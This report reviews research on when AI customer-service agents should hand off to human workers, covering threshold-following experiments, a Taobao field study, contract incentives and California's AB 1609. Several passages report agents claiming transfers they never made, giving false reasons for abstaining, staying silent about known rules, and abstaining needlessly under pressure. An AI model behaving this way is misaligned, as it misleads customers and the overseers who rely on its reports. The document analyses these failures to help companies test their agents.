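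Comparing two replies cut GPT-5's wrong answers by 30 points and its correct ones by only 7. The model could therefore produce information that would have prevented many errors, but it did not use that information by default. A shop can add such a comparison itself.

The ranking is OpenAI's, so it is only a standard of comparison for the other three models. All four developers have released newer models since. SimpleQA also tests recall of obscure facts, whereas a service agent can read help pages, so the agent's error rates will probably differ.

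### Changing only the threshold

A company's own instruction is easier to test because it can specify how confident the agent must be to answer. If an agent follows the instruction, raising that minimum from 50% to 90% should make it abstain more often. It should also never answer a question at 90% that it declined at 50%.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, by the independent researcher Dongsun Moon, applied this test to 12 checkpoints, versions of a model saved at different stages of training. They came from four fully open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. The prompt stated the threshold and how much credit an abstention would earn. In a second version, Moon added a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain". The table gives the average share of 500 short factual questions on which the checkpoints abstained.

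| Prompt | No threshold | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 75%, the added line raised abstention from 20% to 91%, but it did not make the models follow the rule. Models following the rule would abstain more as the threshold rose. Instead, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. The line also made the checkpoints decline about half of the questions when the prompt stated no threshold.

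Abstention did not rise even without the line, where it had plenty of room to, so the lack of room above 93% might not fully explain the flat result with the line. Moon also tested eight other open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. With the line, four of them abstained on 38% to 66% of questions, and raising the threshold added at most 3.4 points.

Without the line, the checkpoints also declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a higher one in 13.5% of cases on average, and in 40.1% for the worst checkpoint. A model that applied the rule with fixed confidence could not do this. Moon notes that the stated threshold might have changed the models' confidence, or that some reversals could be noise.

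With the line, such reversals were rare. The checkpoints could therefore have followed the rule while rating almost every answer below 50%. OLMo 3's released version abstained on nearly all the questions at every threshold, and it got only about a third of those right when the prompt forbade abstention. But a better estimate of confidence would have let the checkpoints answer an average of 46% of the questions at the 50% threshold, with 71% accuracy. A shop that changes the threshold will see the same lack of effect whether the model fails to use it or rates its own answers far too low.

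Small differences in wording affected abstention more than the threshold did. These are the average abstention rates for several prompts, all with a threshold of 75% except the last.

| What the prompt said | Abstained |
|---|---|
| To abstain below 75%, with the credit for abstaining stated | 20% |
| The same, after a request to keep the reply to a few words | 9% |
| To answer only if more than 75% sure and otherwise abstain | 10% |
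| That a wrong answer loses 3 points and a correct one earns 1 | 24% |
| To reply "I don't know" below 75%, with the points for each outcome | 35% |
| To say "I don't know" if it did not know the answer, with no threshold | 55% |

A person would read the third and fifth prompts as setting the same threshold, but one produced three and a half times as many abstentions as the other. A shop that rewrites "hand off if you are not 90% sure" in a friendlier tone may change its handoff rate without meaning to.

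### Supplying the probability

A model might fail to follow a threshold because it cannot estimate its own accuracy. Moon tested this by giving the models the estimate. In the prompt, Moon showed a model its own answer to a question, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and asked the model whether to give the answer or abstain. At a stated probability of 70%, for example, the model should answer under a 50% threshold and abstain under a 90% one.

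The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold. They scored higher, 0.182, when the prompt described the choice abstractly, without the question and answer. In two of the model families, choices depended about as much on the model's own assessment of the answer as on the stated probability, so their low scores may partly reflect a mismatch between the two.

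Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, two of the larger models, did much better, with scores of 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to decide about their own answers without being given a probability, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstentions by only 3.4 and 2.6 points. A company therefore cannot test an agent by asking it what it would do at 70% confidence, because the agent may choose correctly and still not apply the rule to a customer's question.

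### Leading models and stated penalties

Moon's models were small, and all answered questions from memory. Kalai and colleagues gave the four leading models in the first table thresholds of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%, and these models did abstain more as the threshold rose. At 50%, where a wrong answer cancels out a correct one, stating the rule raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 points per question and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

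At 75% and 90%, however, all four scored below zero, which is what a model earns by always abstaining. With a threshold *t* and the matching penalty for errors, the score per question is:

share answered × (accuracy of those answers − t) / (1 − t)

A negative score therefore means that the answers were less accurate than the threshold required. Each model was told to answer only when it was more than 90% likely to be right, but less than 90% of its answers were correct. With handoffs costing the shop $6 and errors costing $60, handing off every question would have been cheaper.

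Kalai and colleagues interpret the negative scores as overconfidence, but a model that estimated its confidence accurately and applied the threshold too loosely would get the same scores. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o departed from the policy in the opposite direction, abstaining far more than its measured confidence justified.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes RiskEval, a test that varies the penalty for a wrong answer and records the model's stated confidence and whether it answers or abstains. Several leading models almost never abstained, even when penalties were so extreme that abstaining often was the best choice.

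They also criticise the models for stating the same confidence whatever the penalty, but this is not a fault, because the penalty for a wrong answer does not change the probability that an answer is right. A shop wants the stated confidence to stay the same and the decision whether to answer to vary with the penalty. According to Moon's review of the study, applying a threshold to the stated confidence afterwards improved the scores, so the confidence contained information that the models did not use in their decisions.

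The two results on leading models are hard to reconcile, possibly because Kalai and colleagues described a reward for abstaining, whereas RiskEval described penalties for errors. In *I-CALM*, another experiment cited by Moon, the reward for abstaining influenced models far more than the penalty did. But Kalai and colleagues found similar performance when they tried the penalty wording in a small comparison. A shop would do best to test the exact wording and model it plans to use.

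### Applying the threshold outside the model

If a model does not follow a confidence threshold in its prompt, a company can use ordinary code to compare the model's confidence with the threshold. Moon tested this with P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true, after correcting that probability using questions with known answers. The table compares this method with the "I abstain" line on the same 500 questions.

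| Threshold | Answered, with the line | Accuracy | Answered, outside threshold | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 75% | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 90% | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

Unlike the line, the outside threshold controls how many questions the model answers. The outside threshold scored clearly more points than the line at 50%. At 75% the difference was too small to be certain, and at 90% both policies scored almost the same as always abstaining. The advantage at 50% seems to come from answering more questions, because Moon found no clear evidence that using P(True) led to a better choice of questions to answer.

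This comparison also favoured the outside threshold, because the correction used answers to the same set of questions. When Moon corrected P(True) on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied it to PopQA, which includes many obscure facts, the models answered too often at 75% and scored lower than if they had always abstained. Similarly, if a shop sets its threshold using delivery questions, its agent could answer too often when customers ask about marketplace returns.

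How well a correction works also depends on the number of checked answers behind it. For OLMo 3 at a 75% threshold, a correction based on 100 checked answers scored lower than always abstaining, while one based on 200 scored slightly higher.

### Training a model to read the threshold

Moon also tried to teach the released OLMo 3 model to follow stated thresholds. The training used 2,276 trivia questions, each paired once with a 50% threshold and once with a 90% threshold. The target response was the model's own answer if its corrected P(True) was above the threshold, and "I don't know" otherwise. Moon repeated the training three times with different random seeds, then tested the models on thresholds not used in training.

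| Stated threshold | Used in training? | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | No | 17% |
| 50% | Yes | 31% |
| 60% | No | 4% |
| 75% | No | 1% |
| 90% | Yes | 0% |

The model answered fewer questions at 30% than at 50%, although a model that had learned the rule would answer the most questions at 30%. At 75% it answered almost none, withholding about 95% of the correct answers it should have given. At 90%, only 3.3% of the training questions had an answer as their target, so the model may have learned something close to "abstain whenever the number is high".

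A second version, trained on four thresholds, did better. It answered 64% of questions at a threshold of 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%, and it beat always abstaining at 40% and 60%, two thresholds it was not trained on. It still failed the test Moon had set in advance, mainly because its choices at a new threshold matched the training rule for a neighbouring threshold at least as closely as the rule for the new one. Moon trained this version only once and on 50% more examples, so the extra thresholds may not fully explain the improvement.

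The most worrying result for a company is that one added line undid the trained abstention. At the 75% threshold, the first version went from answering 1% of questions to answering over 90% when "Keep your reply to a few words" was added. The second version also went back to answering. A shop could well add such a line to make its agent's messages fit a phone screen, and its handoff rule would then stop working.

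These results don't rule out training as a solution. Qwen2.5-7B, trained once in the same way as the first version, improved from −0.054 to 0.088 points per question at the unseen 75% threshold. Moon used one training method on short factual questions, and a larger model or more varied prompts might give a better result.

### The agent's account of why it stopped

A service agent may give a reason for a handoff, such as "the help pages do not cover this". A company that uses these reasons to decide which help articles to write needs them to be correct.

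In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite to judge the conclusions in 1,000 logic problems, each of which was either true or false. When the prompt also offered "Unknown", the models chose it on 34.5% of the problems, and their accuracy fell by about 20 points. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Triangular" had almost the same effect. On four sets of ordinary multiple-choice questions, adding "Unknown" made little difference.

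Ling and colleagues then removed the "Unknown" option from the problems on which a model had chosen it. The models got about 66% of these problems right, and the researchers conclude that the models could have answered all along. That overstates the result, because guessing gets half of true-or-false questions right. A model would also score 66% if it knew the answer to 32% of the problems and guessed the rest. In that case, a shop with a 90% threshold would want the model to abstain on the 68% it could only guess, so only about a third of the abstentions would have been needless.

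However, the models' explanations were clearly wrong. When asked whether they had chosen "Unknown" because they could not solve the problem or because it had no answer, they chose the second explanation in 94.6% to 100% of cases. These were the only two choices, so the models could not have reported that the extra option had influenced them.

The models' written reasoning was not a reliable guide either. In about 41% of the abstentions, a classifier labeled the reasoning as having reached the correct conclusion before the model answered "Unknown". The figure is rough because the classifier misclassified about a third of the reasoning even when there was no "Unknown" option.

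If an agent can report that a solvable problem has no answer, it can also report that a help article is missing when it has overlooked it. Before the shop writes a new article about marketplace returns, a worker should search the existing pages for some of the cases that the agent said were not covered.

### Claims of a transfer that did not happen

An agent can promise a transfer without calling the transfer tool. *AgentAbstain*'s figures on post-hoc abstention do not include these cases, but a company can measure how often they occur by checking every promise against its own tool-call log. The figures below are an invented example of 1,000 conversations.

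| | Transfer tool called | Transfer tool not called |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tells the customer about a transfer | 52 | 8 |
| Agent does not mention a transfer | 8 | 932 |

Eight customers are waiting for a worker because the agent announced a transfer it never made, and another eight were moved to a queue without notice. The totals hide these errors because the agent announced 60 transfers and the log also contains 60. The company has to compare the agent's announcements with its calls to the transfer tool in each conversation. It should also check that each call created a case in the workers' queue, because the tool may have returned an error that the agent ignored.

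The easiest way to prevent false promises of a transfer is to have the queue software announce it instead of the agent. The agent can only request a transfer, and the customer sees "A colleague will take over" only after the queue has accepted the case. The agent could still promise a transfer in its own words, so the company would need to block or flag such sentences.

### Customers who insist

An agent may follow its instructions with a cooperative customer but drop them under pressure. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the simulated airline, shop and phone-company customers of *τ²-bench*. Each customer was given a mistaken idea to suggest, such as that an upgrade to business class would solve the problem, and would give it up if the agent objected. The table shows the average score for completing the tasks.

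| Model | Ordinary customer | Customer with a mistaken suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.2% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.1% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 91.4% | 67.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.8% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 85.6% | 53.8% |

These scores measure whether the agent completed the task correctly, not whether it handed off when it should have. Still, they show that a confident customer can change what an agent does.

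Wu and colleagues then made the customer repeat the suggestion until the agent explained why it would not help. They conclude that this made agents perform worse, but most of the loss came from the first suggestion. Across three Gemini models and three kinds of business, repeating the suggestion added at most about five percentage points to the loss, and in one case the loss was slightly smaller.

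Instructing the agent to expect insistence and defend the correct solution helped much more. On the airline tasks, the insistent customer cut Gemini 3.7 Flash's score by 53.3% without this instruction and by 15.6% with it.

In one printed conversation, a customer demands compensation for a flight that has already taken place, which the airline's rules do not allow. The agent declines. The customer then asks whether it is calling them a liar and demands a supervisor, and the agent announces a transfer. Its reasoning shows that it knew the rule on refunds, which a transfer cannot change. Wu and colleagues describe the agent's response as surrender.

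But the customer did ask for a person, and in Spain an airline covered by the customer-service law would have to provide one. The same transfer can therefore be needless under one company's policy and required under another's, so each company has to state in its instructions whether the agent should make it. The conversation shows that pressure can lead to such a transfer, but Wu and colleagues don't report how often it does.

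The study also compared the agents' reasoning with their messages to the customer. On average, the agents recognised the rule or the flaw in the suggestion in 92.1% of conversations. When the three Gemini models recognised it, they still failed to tell the customer 23% to 34% of the time. This fell to between 8% and 10% when the customer was insistent and the models were instructed to defend the correct solution. A language model made these judgements, so the exact rates are uncertain. A shop worker who reads only the conversation would conclude that an agent that stayed silent did not know the policy, and might add a help article when the agent needs an instruction to speak up.

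### Wording that moves abstention in both directions

Pressure can also change whether an agent says it does not know. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) collected wrong answers that four open models had given to difficult research questions. They then asked the questions again with the wrong answer in the conversation. In one version, it appeared as the model's own confident statement. In another, the user claimed to be certain of it and asked the model to confirm it.

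In this part of the study, the models could not search. They received text on the right subject that lacked the answer, as an agent would if its help page did not cover marketplace sellers. A confident earlier answer lowered the abstention rate by 31.9 percentage points for Gemma and 6.7 for gpt-oss. An insistent user raised the rate by 41.3 points for gpt-oss and 21.1 for Qwen3.5, but hardly changed it for Gemma. Nemotron almost never abstained under any wording.

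The effect on Gemma is especially dangerous in long conversations. Of the 383 questions on which Gemma abstained without the earlier answer, it still abstained on 190 when it saw that answer, but repeated the wrong answer on 160. If a shop's agent states at the start of a chat that marketplace returns close after 30 days, it may be less likely to admit later that it does not know.

Insistence also caused some needless abstention. On questions the text did answer, gpt-oss abstained 0.4% of the time when the conversation contained no wrong answer and 8.3% of the time when the user insisted on one. Its accuracy fell from 94.9% to 82.4%. A customer who writes "I am certain I have 60 days, please confirm" might get a handoff even though the help page lists 30 days.

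Pagadala and colleagues changed the speaker and the wording together, so it isn't clear which mattered. The insistent user also asked for confirmation, and the scoring could count a reply that declined to confirm as an abstention. The test used research questions and no company policy, but a shop can try the same two changes on its own test cases.

### A check that a company can run

None of these experiments tested a company's live service agent, so a company has to test its own. Moon recommends reporting how often a model abstains, whether its decisions change with the stated threshold, and which questions it answers. A company can measure all three by running the same cases under two thresholds and keeping the rest of the prompt the same.

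Suppose an organization has 400 past cases in which the agent drafted an answer, and workers found 308 of the drafts correct. It tests two agents with thresholds of 60% and 90%. The results are invented.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Handoffs at a 60% threshold | 160 | 60 |
| Handoffs at a 90% threshold | 164 | 164 |
| Cases handed off at 60% but answered at 90% | 45 | 4 |
| Answers sent at 90% | 236 | 236 |
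| Of these, correct | 194 (82%) | 217 (92%) |
| Total cost at 90% | $3,504 | $2,124 |

Agent A hands off almost as many cases with 60% in its prompt as with 90%, so the number has little effect on it. The handoff rate at 90% alone would not show this, because both agents hand off 41% of cases at that setting. Agent A also chooses poorly which cases to hand off. At $6 a handoff and $60 an error, it costs more than the $2,400 the shop would pay to hand off every case, while agent B costs less.

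The shop should run each threshold at least twice to measure how much the results vary by chance. If 40 decisions change between two runs with the same prompt, agent A's 45 reversals mean very little. The shop should also count handoffs from the log, because counts based on the text of replies can depend heavily on the method. For one of Moon's models, a grader that judged the meaning of replies counted 20% as abstentions, while a rule that looked for phrases such as "I don't know" in the first sentence counted 1%.

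An agent should hand off some cases whether the confidence threshold is 60% or 90%. These include requests that only a manager may approve and, if the shop's policy grants them, customers' requests for a person. If the agent hands off fewer of these cases at the lower threshold, it is applying the threshold to cases that a rule about authority should decide.

The last step is to repeat the test with changes that should not affect handoffs, such as a request for short replies, a more polite version of the same rule, or a customer who insists on a wrong return period. If handoffs vary more than they do between identical runs, the agent is responding to something other than the policy. The shop can then move the rule into code outside the model, or repeat the whole test each time someone edits the prompt.

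## What happens to the customer after the handoff

Calling the transfer tool puts a case in a queue, but the customer still has no answer. A handoff is complete when a worker has received the case, knows what the agent has said and done, and has the access and authority to resolve it. An agent can stop at the right moment and still fail the customer if any of these is missing.

### What the worker needs

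If no worker picks up the case of the 40-day-old marketplace blender, the customer waits without getting a reply. If a worker picks it up but cannot look up the seller's terms, the worker will have to transfer the customer again. A worker who cannot see the conversation will ask the customer to explain everything again and will not know if the AI agent gave a wrong answer that needs correcting.

| What to pass on | In the blender case | Best source |
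|---|---|---|
| The request | The customer wants to return a blender after 40 days | The agent's summary, with the conversation attached |
| Facts already checked | Order number, purchase date and seller | The order system |
| Articles already read | The returns page, which covers only the shop's own goods | The retrieval log |
| What the agent told the customer | The help pages do not cover this seller | The conversation |
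| Actions taken | None, so no return is open | The tool log |
| Reason for stopping | Missing knowledge | The agent's abstention record |
| Decision needed | Whether the seller accepts returns after 40 days | The agent's summary |
| What the customer expects next | A reply by noon tomorrow | The queue software |

Software should fill in the agent's actions from the tool log. If the agent falsely says it did not open a return, a worker might believe this and open a second one for the same blender.

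*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* splits this information between two records. The abstention record gives the category of the problem, here insufficient evidence. The handoff record lists the current status, the next action, anything blocking it and the policy limits that apply. The case is transferred only after the receiver accepts it, so an unaccepted transfer remains visible as unfinished.

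The proposal illustrates this with a shift change at a software company. One worker's note to the next shift covers three tickets. The first needs nothing until the customer replies, and the second is with the legal team. The third has an AI draft that quotes an outdated shipping policy, so the note includes the warning "do not approve as-is". A shop's agent should add a similar warning if it passes on an unsent draft about the 30-day limit, because a busy worker might otherwise send it.

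In that example, a whole shift can accept the tickets as a group. A shop should also require the name of one worker, since a case assigned only to the shift may go unanswered. The protocol's log is permanent, so *CHAP* recommends keeping personal data elsewhere and storing only a reference to it. The worker can use the order number to look up the customer's address.

*CHAP* is still a draft and lists testing in real organisations as future work. It is useful as a checklist, but there is no evidence yet that its records lead to better outcomes for customers.

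### An experiment with 647 workers

The most direct evidence on outcomes comes from Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* reports an experiment there in August 2024 with 647 customer-service workers and 680,676 chats. Workers handled every chat themselves for the first two weeks. From 15 to 31 August, 302 randomly chosen workers also supervised an AI agent, while the other 345 continued without it.

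Alibaba let the agent attempt only standard problems with a set procedure. Chats about these problems made up fewer than 10% of all chats at the time and 5.8% of those in the study. The agent used a language model to identify the problem, ask follow-up questions and apply the procedure. A worker supervised each of these chats and took over if a monitoring program raised an alarm or the worker decided to step in.

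The table shows how results changed for the workers who had the agent, compared with those who did not. A repeat contact means the customer came back about the same problem within seven days. Customers rated the service from 1 to 5.

| Chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible for the agent | −15% | No clear change (+2.3 points) | −0.41 |
| Not eligible | −2% | No clear change (+0.2 points) | +0.09 |
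| All | −3% | No clear change (+0.3 points) | No clear change (+0.06) |

The researchers analysed the logarithm of duration and read the results directly as percentages, which is far off for large changes. The durations here and in the next table are correctly converted from the logarithms.

Because Alibaba assigned workers at random, these results are good evidence of the combined effect of the agent and its supervision. Eligible chats became faster, but customers liked them less. The effect on repeat contacts is uncertain, because the margin of error runs from a slight fall to a rise of about five percentage points. When the researchers analysed the data by hour instead of by day, the rise was 2.5 percentage points and statistically significant. The paper's conclusion that the agent did not materially affect whether problems were solved is therefore too strong.

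Customers whose chats were ineligible for the agent, so that it never handled them, gave slightly higher ratings. Workers who had the agent switched away from these chats less often and spent about six seconds less on other chats during each one. Because ineligible chats were far more common, their small gain in ratings offset the larger loss on eligible chats in the overall average.

### Which handoffs went well

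The researchers then divided the agent's chats by how they ended. They paired each one with a chat that a worker without the agent had handled from start to finish. The two chats in each pair were similar in the type of problem, the customer's history, the worker's past performance, and the mood and urgency of the customer's first message. This left 11,069 pairs.

| What happened in the agent's chat | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Average rating |
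|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program detected a problem beyond the agent's ability | 44.1% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| The program detected frustration or doubt | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| The worker stepped in first | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.524 |
| No handoff | 35.0% | −48% | No clear change | −0.858 |

Workers took over 65% of these chats, even though Alibaba had selected them as suitable for the agent. Chats handed off because of technical limits took longer than ordinary human chats but showed no clear loss of quality, which is encouraging for a shop whose agent hands off the blender question because it lacks the seller's terms. But only about one in six of these customers left a rating, so the study could have missed a drop of up to 0.18 points.

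Customers who became frustrated before the handoff fared worst. Their chats took 50% longer than comparable chats with human workers, they contacted support again more often, and their ratings were almost one point lower. Ratings also fell when the worker stepped in before the customer became frustrated, but by less, and these customers may have contacted support again less often.

Chats with no handoff took about half the usual time and led to no more repeat contacts, yet customers rated them 0.858 points lower. Weighted by each group's share of chats, they account for about two-thirds of the total fall in ratings. The researchers attribute the low ratings to the agent's communication style, since the problems seemed to be solved just as often. That is plausible, but some customers may have given up instead of coming back, and they would not be counted as repeat contacts.

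Alibaba randomly chose which workers had the agent, but the course of each conversation determined whether and why a handoff occurred, so the comparison between kinds of handoff was not randomised. Matching on the first message cannot remove this problem, because it pairs a customer who became angry in the agent's chat with one who began in a similar mood but may have stayed calm throughout. Part of the 0.928-point gap may therefore reflect customers who would have become angry with anyone.

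These figures also do not measure the benefit of the handoff itself, so the 0.928-point fall does not mean that a shop should leave frustrated customers with the agent. Measuring that benefit would require comparing frustrated customers who reached a worker with equally frustrated customers who stayed with the agent.

### Late handoffs and workers' effort

The researchers suggest that results with frustrated customers were poor because workers who take over a chat that has already gone wrong expect to fail and make less effort. Handoffs for frustration tended to come late in the chat, when the customer's messages had already become more negative. Technical handoffs and those started by workers came earlier.

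| After the handoff | Technical limit | Frustration | Worker stepped in first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker's messages | 10.0 | 8.9 | 9.9 |
| Average delay before a reply | 20.0 seconds | 21.0 seconds | 18.7 seconds |
| Worker's share of all exchanges | 65% | 43% | 60% |
| Chats in which the worker took the initiative | 58% | 44% | 57% |

A language model judged whether workers took the initiative. By its ratings, they also looked for less information and offered less specific solutions after a frustration handoff, but showed about as much empathy. These patterns fit the explanation, but the differences are smaller than the paper's phrase "much less effort" suggests. Workers sent about one fewer message, and the difference in reply time between frustration and technical handoffs could be due to chance.

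The share of exchanges a worker handles is also a poor measure of effort, because a worker who takes over late has less of the conversation left. The evidence on timing places each handoff on a scale from the start to the end of the chat, so the same handoff looks later if the worker then ends the chat quickly.

Pay may matter too. Workers earned a bonus for quality on ineligible chats, but their pay for eligible ones depended only on how many they handled. A worker who spent 15 minutes winning back an angry customer earned no more for that chat than one who closed it in five. The same pay applied to technical handoffs, so pay alone can't explain the difference between the two groups, though calming an angry customer may take more unpaid effort.

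Earlier handoffs are still reasonable to try. A shop could test them by randomly assigning chats to go to a worker at either the first or the second sign of frustration. Comparing all customers who showed a first sign, including those who then calmed down, would avoid the selection problem in the Alibaba data.

The system is also old for a language model, since Alibaba developed it in May 2024. A current agent would probably solve more of the problems that led to technical handoffs and might communicate better, so the 65% handoff rate and the low ratings are poor predictions for a new system. The difficulty of helping a customer who is already angry depends less on the model and may have changed less.

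### Targets and prices that discourage handoffs

A company can design a good handoff and still discourage its use by rewarding *containment*, the share of conversations that end without a human worker. A correct answer, a wrong answer and a customer who gives up all raise containment equally. On Taobao, the 35% of agent chats with no handoff would have counted as successes, despite their low ratings.

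A *resolution rate* is supposed to count only solved problems, so it depends on how the company decides that a problem is solved. Asking the customer is better than assuming success when the customer leaves, but a customer who is asked right away can still be wrong. The customer with the blender might accept the 30-day reply and say the question is settled. Even in the Taobao study, where workers handled most chats, 43% of all chats led to a repeat contact within a week. A measure taken when the chat ends would miss these repeat contacts.

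If the agent's supplier is paid per resolved case, it has a similar reason to avoid handoffs. Suppose a shop pays $1 for every case the agent closes without a person, and 100 customers ask about marketplace returns. The 30-day reply is right for 85 of them. As before, a handoff costs the shop $6 and a wrong answer costs $60.

| | Agent answers all 100 | Agent hands off all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fee to the supplier | $100 | $0 |
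| Workers' time | $0 | $600 |
| Wrong answers | $900 | $0 |
| Total cost to the shop | $1,000 | $600 |

The shop saves $400 if the agent hands off, but the supplier loses its whole fee. Paying only for correct answers would not solve the problem, because the supplier would still earn $85 by guessing and nothing by handing off. Right-or-wrong grading creates the same incentive in a test.

The contract could instead deduct $9 for each wrong answer. The supplier would then lose $50 by guessing ($85 − 15 × $9 = −$50), so it would do better to hand off. The $9 matches the 90% threshold that the cost rule gives for these prices. The shop would have to check a random sample of answers to find the errors.

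A flat fee per conversation is simpler. It removes the supplier's reason to avoid handoffs, but also its direct reward for solving more cases.

PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that Zendesk, a supplier of customer-service software, no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. This is a trade-press report, and the contract determines what counts as finished. If the terms work as described, a shop does not pay both Zendesk and its own worker for the same case. But Zendesk then earns nothing from a justified handoff, so it still has a reason to keep cases away from workers.

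These examples show what each contract rewards, but not how suppliers respond. A supplier that wants to keep its customers also has reasons to prevent expensive errors. The Alibaba experiment does not show how suppliers respond either, because Alibaba developed its own agent and did not vary how anyone was paid for handoffs.

*CHAP*'s sample rule for giving an agent more independence requires the agent's abstention rate to fall within an expected range, so abstaining too rarely or too often blocks the promotion. An agent could stay within that range and still hand off the wrong cases, so a shop should also track the missed-handoff rate in a checked sample, repeat contacts within a week, and the time from the handoff to a worker's first useful reply.

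### California's 15-minute rule

From 1 January 2027, California's Assembly Bill 1609 will limit how much large companies can keep customers from reaching workers. According to its text in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), the bill covers private businesses that provide goods and services to customers and have more than $500 million in annual US revenue. It protects people whose account address is in California, wherever the company is based. It applies to telephone service and online chat, whether or not the company uses AI.

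During regular business hours, a covered company must let customers ask for a person through a simple command, menu option or spoken request. It must then make a good-faith effort to do one of two things:

- connect the customer to a person within 15 minutes
- give the customer a specific appointment, within one business day, at which a person will call or connect.

After the connection, the company must try to keep each wait to 15 minutes and the total wait to one hour. The total includes time in escalation queues, so the company cannot meet the rule by connecting the customer quickly and then transferring them between departments for hours.

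In the blender example, a call at 10:00 the next morning would meet the standard. A promise that "someone will email you soon" probably would not, because it gives no specific time. A shop that uses delayed replies to shorten its queue would therefore need to book appointments for customers who ask for a person.

The 15-minute limit does not apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail. The law also excludes business-to-business lines, consumer reporting agencies, hospitals' communications about care and billing, and telephone and water services that comply with certain state rules. It excuses delays caused by emergencies, system outages or unforeseen circumstances beyond the company's control, which probably would not include a yearly holiday rush.

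A company also doesn't have to open a new channel. If it has no telephone service on 1 January 2027, it can keep serving customers online, provided they can promptly reach a person there.

The duty is weaker than a guaranteed 15-minute connection, because companies satisfy the good-faith requirement if they use commercially reasonable and practicable standards designed to achieve compliance. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. Customers cannot sue under the law itself, but according to National Law Review's *California’s New Chatbot Law Requires Human Customer-Service Access*, they may be able to use a violation as the basis for a claim under the state's unfair competition law.

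The limit was a compromise: Zbur, the bill's sponsor in the legislature, first proposed five minutes, and lobbyists at one point asked for up to an hour, according to GovTech. An earlier version described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee would also have required companies to estimate the waiting time and let customers choose between text, email and phone. The final law omits both requirements, although an estimate would help customers decide whether to wait or book an appointment.

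The California Chamber of Commerce and other organisations opposed the bill. Their letter about the June version, *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), argues that the bill would impose significant costs, raise prices for consumers and might reduce service quality. Staffing costs are a real concern, since a company that needs a worker free within 15 minutes must pay for some idle time. The appointment option in the final law reduces that cost by letting companies move requests to quieter hours. The law has not yet taken effect, so it is unknown whether service will get better or worse.

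Spain's Law 10/2025, described earlier, covers many smaller companies and sets a stricter standard of three minutes on average for phone calls. Laws in Maine and Utah focus on telling customers that they are dealing with a chatbot, according to National Law Review. California also prohibits companies from presenting a chatbot as human, but disclosure alone would not help a customer who already knows that the agent is software and cannot reach a person.

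### A right to a person does not make an agent stop

California's law requires a covered shop to provide a person when the customer asks for one, but the law does not require the agent to notice when it lacks an answer. The table shows the two situations separately for such a shop.

| | Customer asks for a person | Customer does not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Agent has good grounds for its answer | The law requires access to a person | The agent can answer |
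| Agent lacks good grounds | The law and a sound abstention policy both call for a handoff | Only the abstention policy calls for a handoff |

The blender case falls in the bottom right. If the agent replies, "No, returns close after 30 days," the customer may believe it and never ask for a person. The shop would have complied with the rule on access to a person, even though its agent answered without adequate grounds. It could still be liable for the statement, as Air Canada was, but only after the customer has relied on a wrong answer.

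In the top right, a handoff would be unnecessary. In the top left, the agent should transfer the customer without first making them listen to its answer or explain why that answer was unsatisfactory.

A legal right to reach a person also does not guarantee a completed handoff. California's law requires that customers be able to reach a "customer service agent," which it defines as a human who provides service or support. It does not require that person to have read the conversation or to have authority over marketplace returns. A worker who answers within two minutes and repeats the 30-day page would meet the time limit, but the customer would still not know whether the seller will take the blender back.
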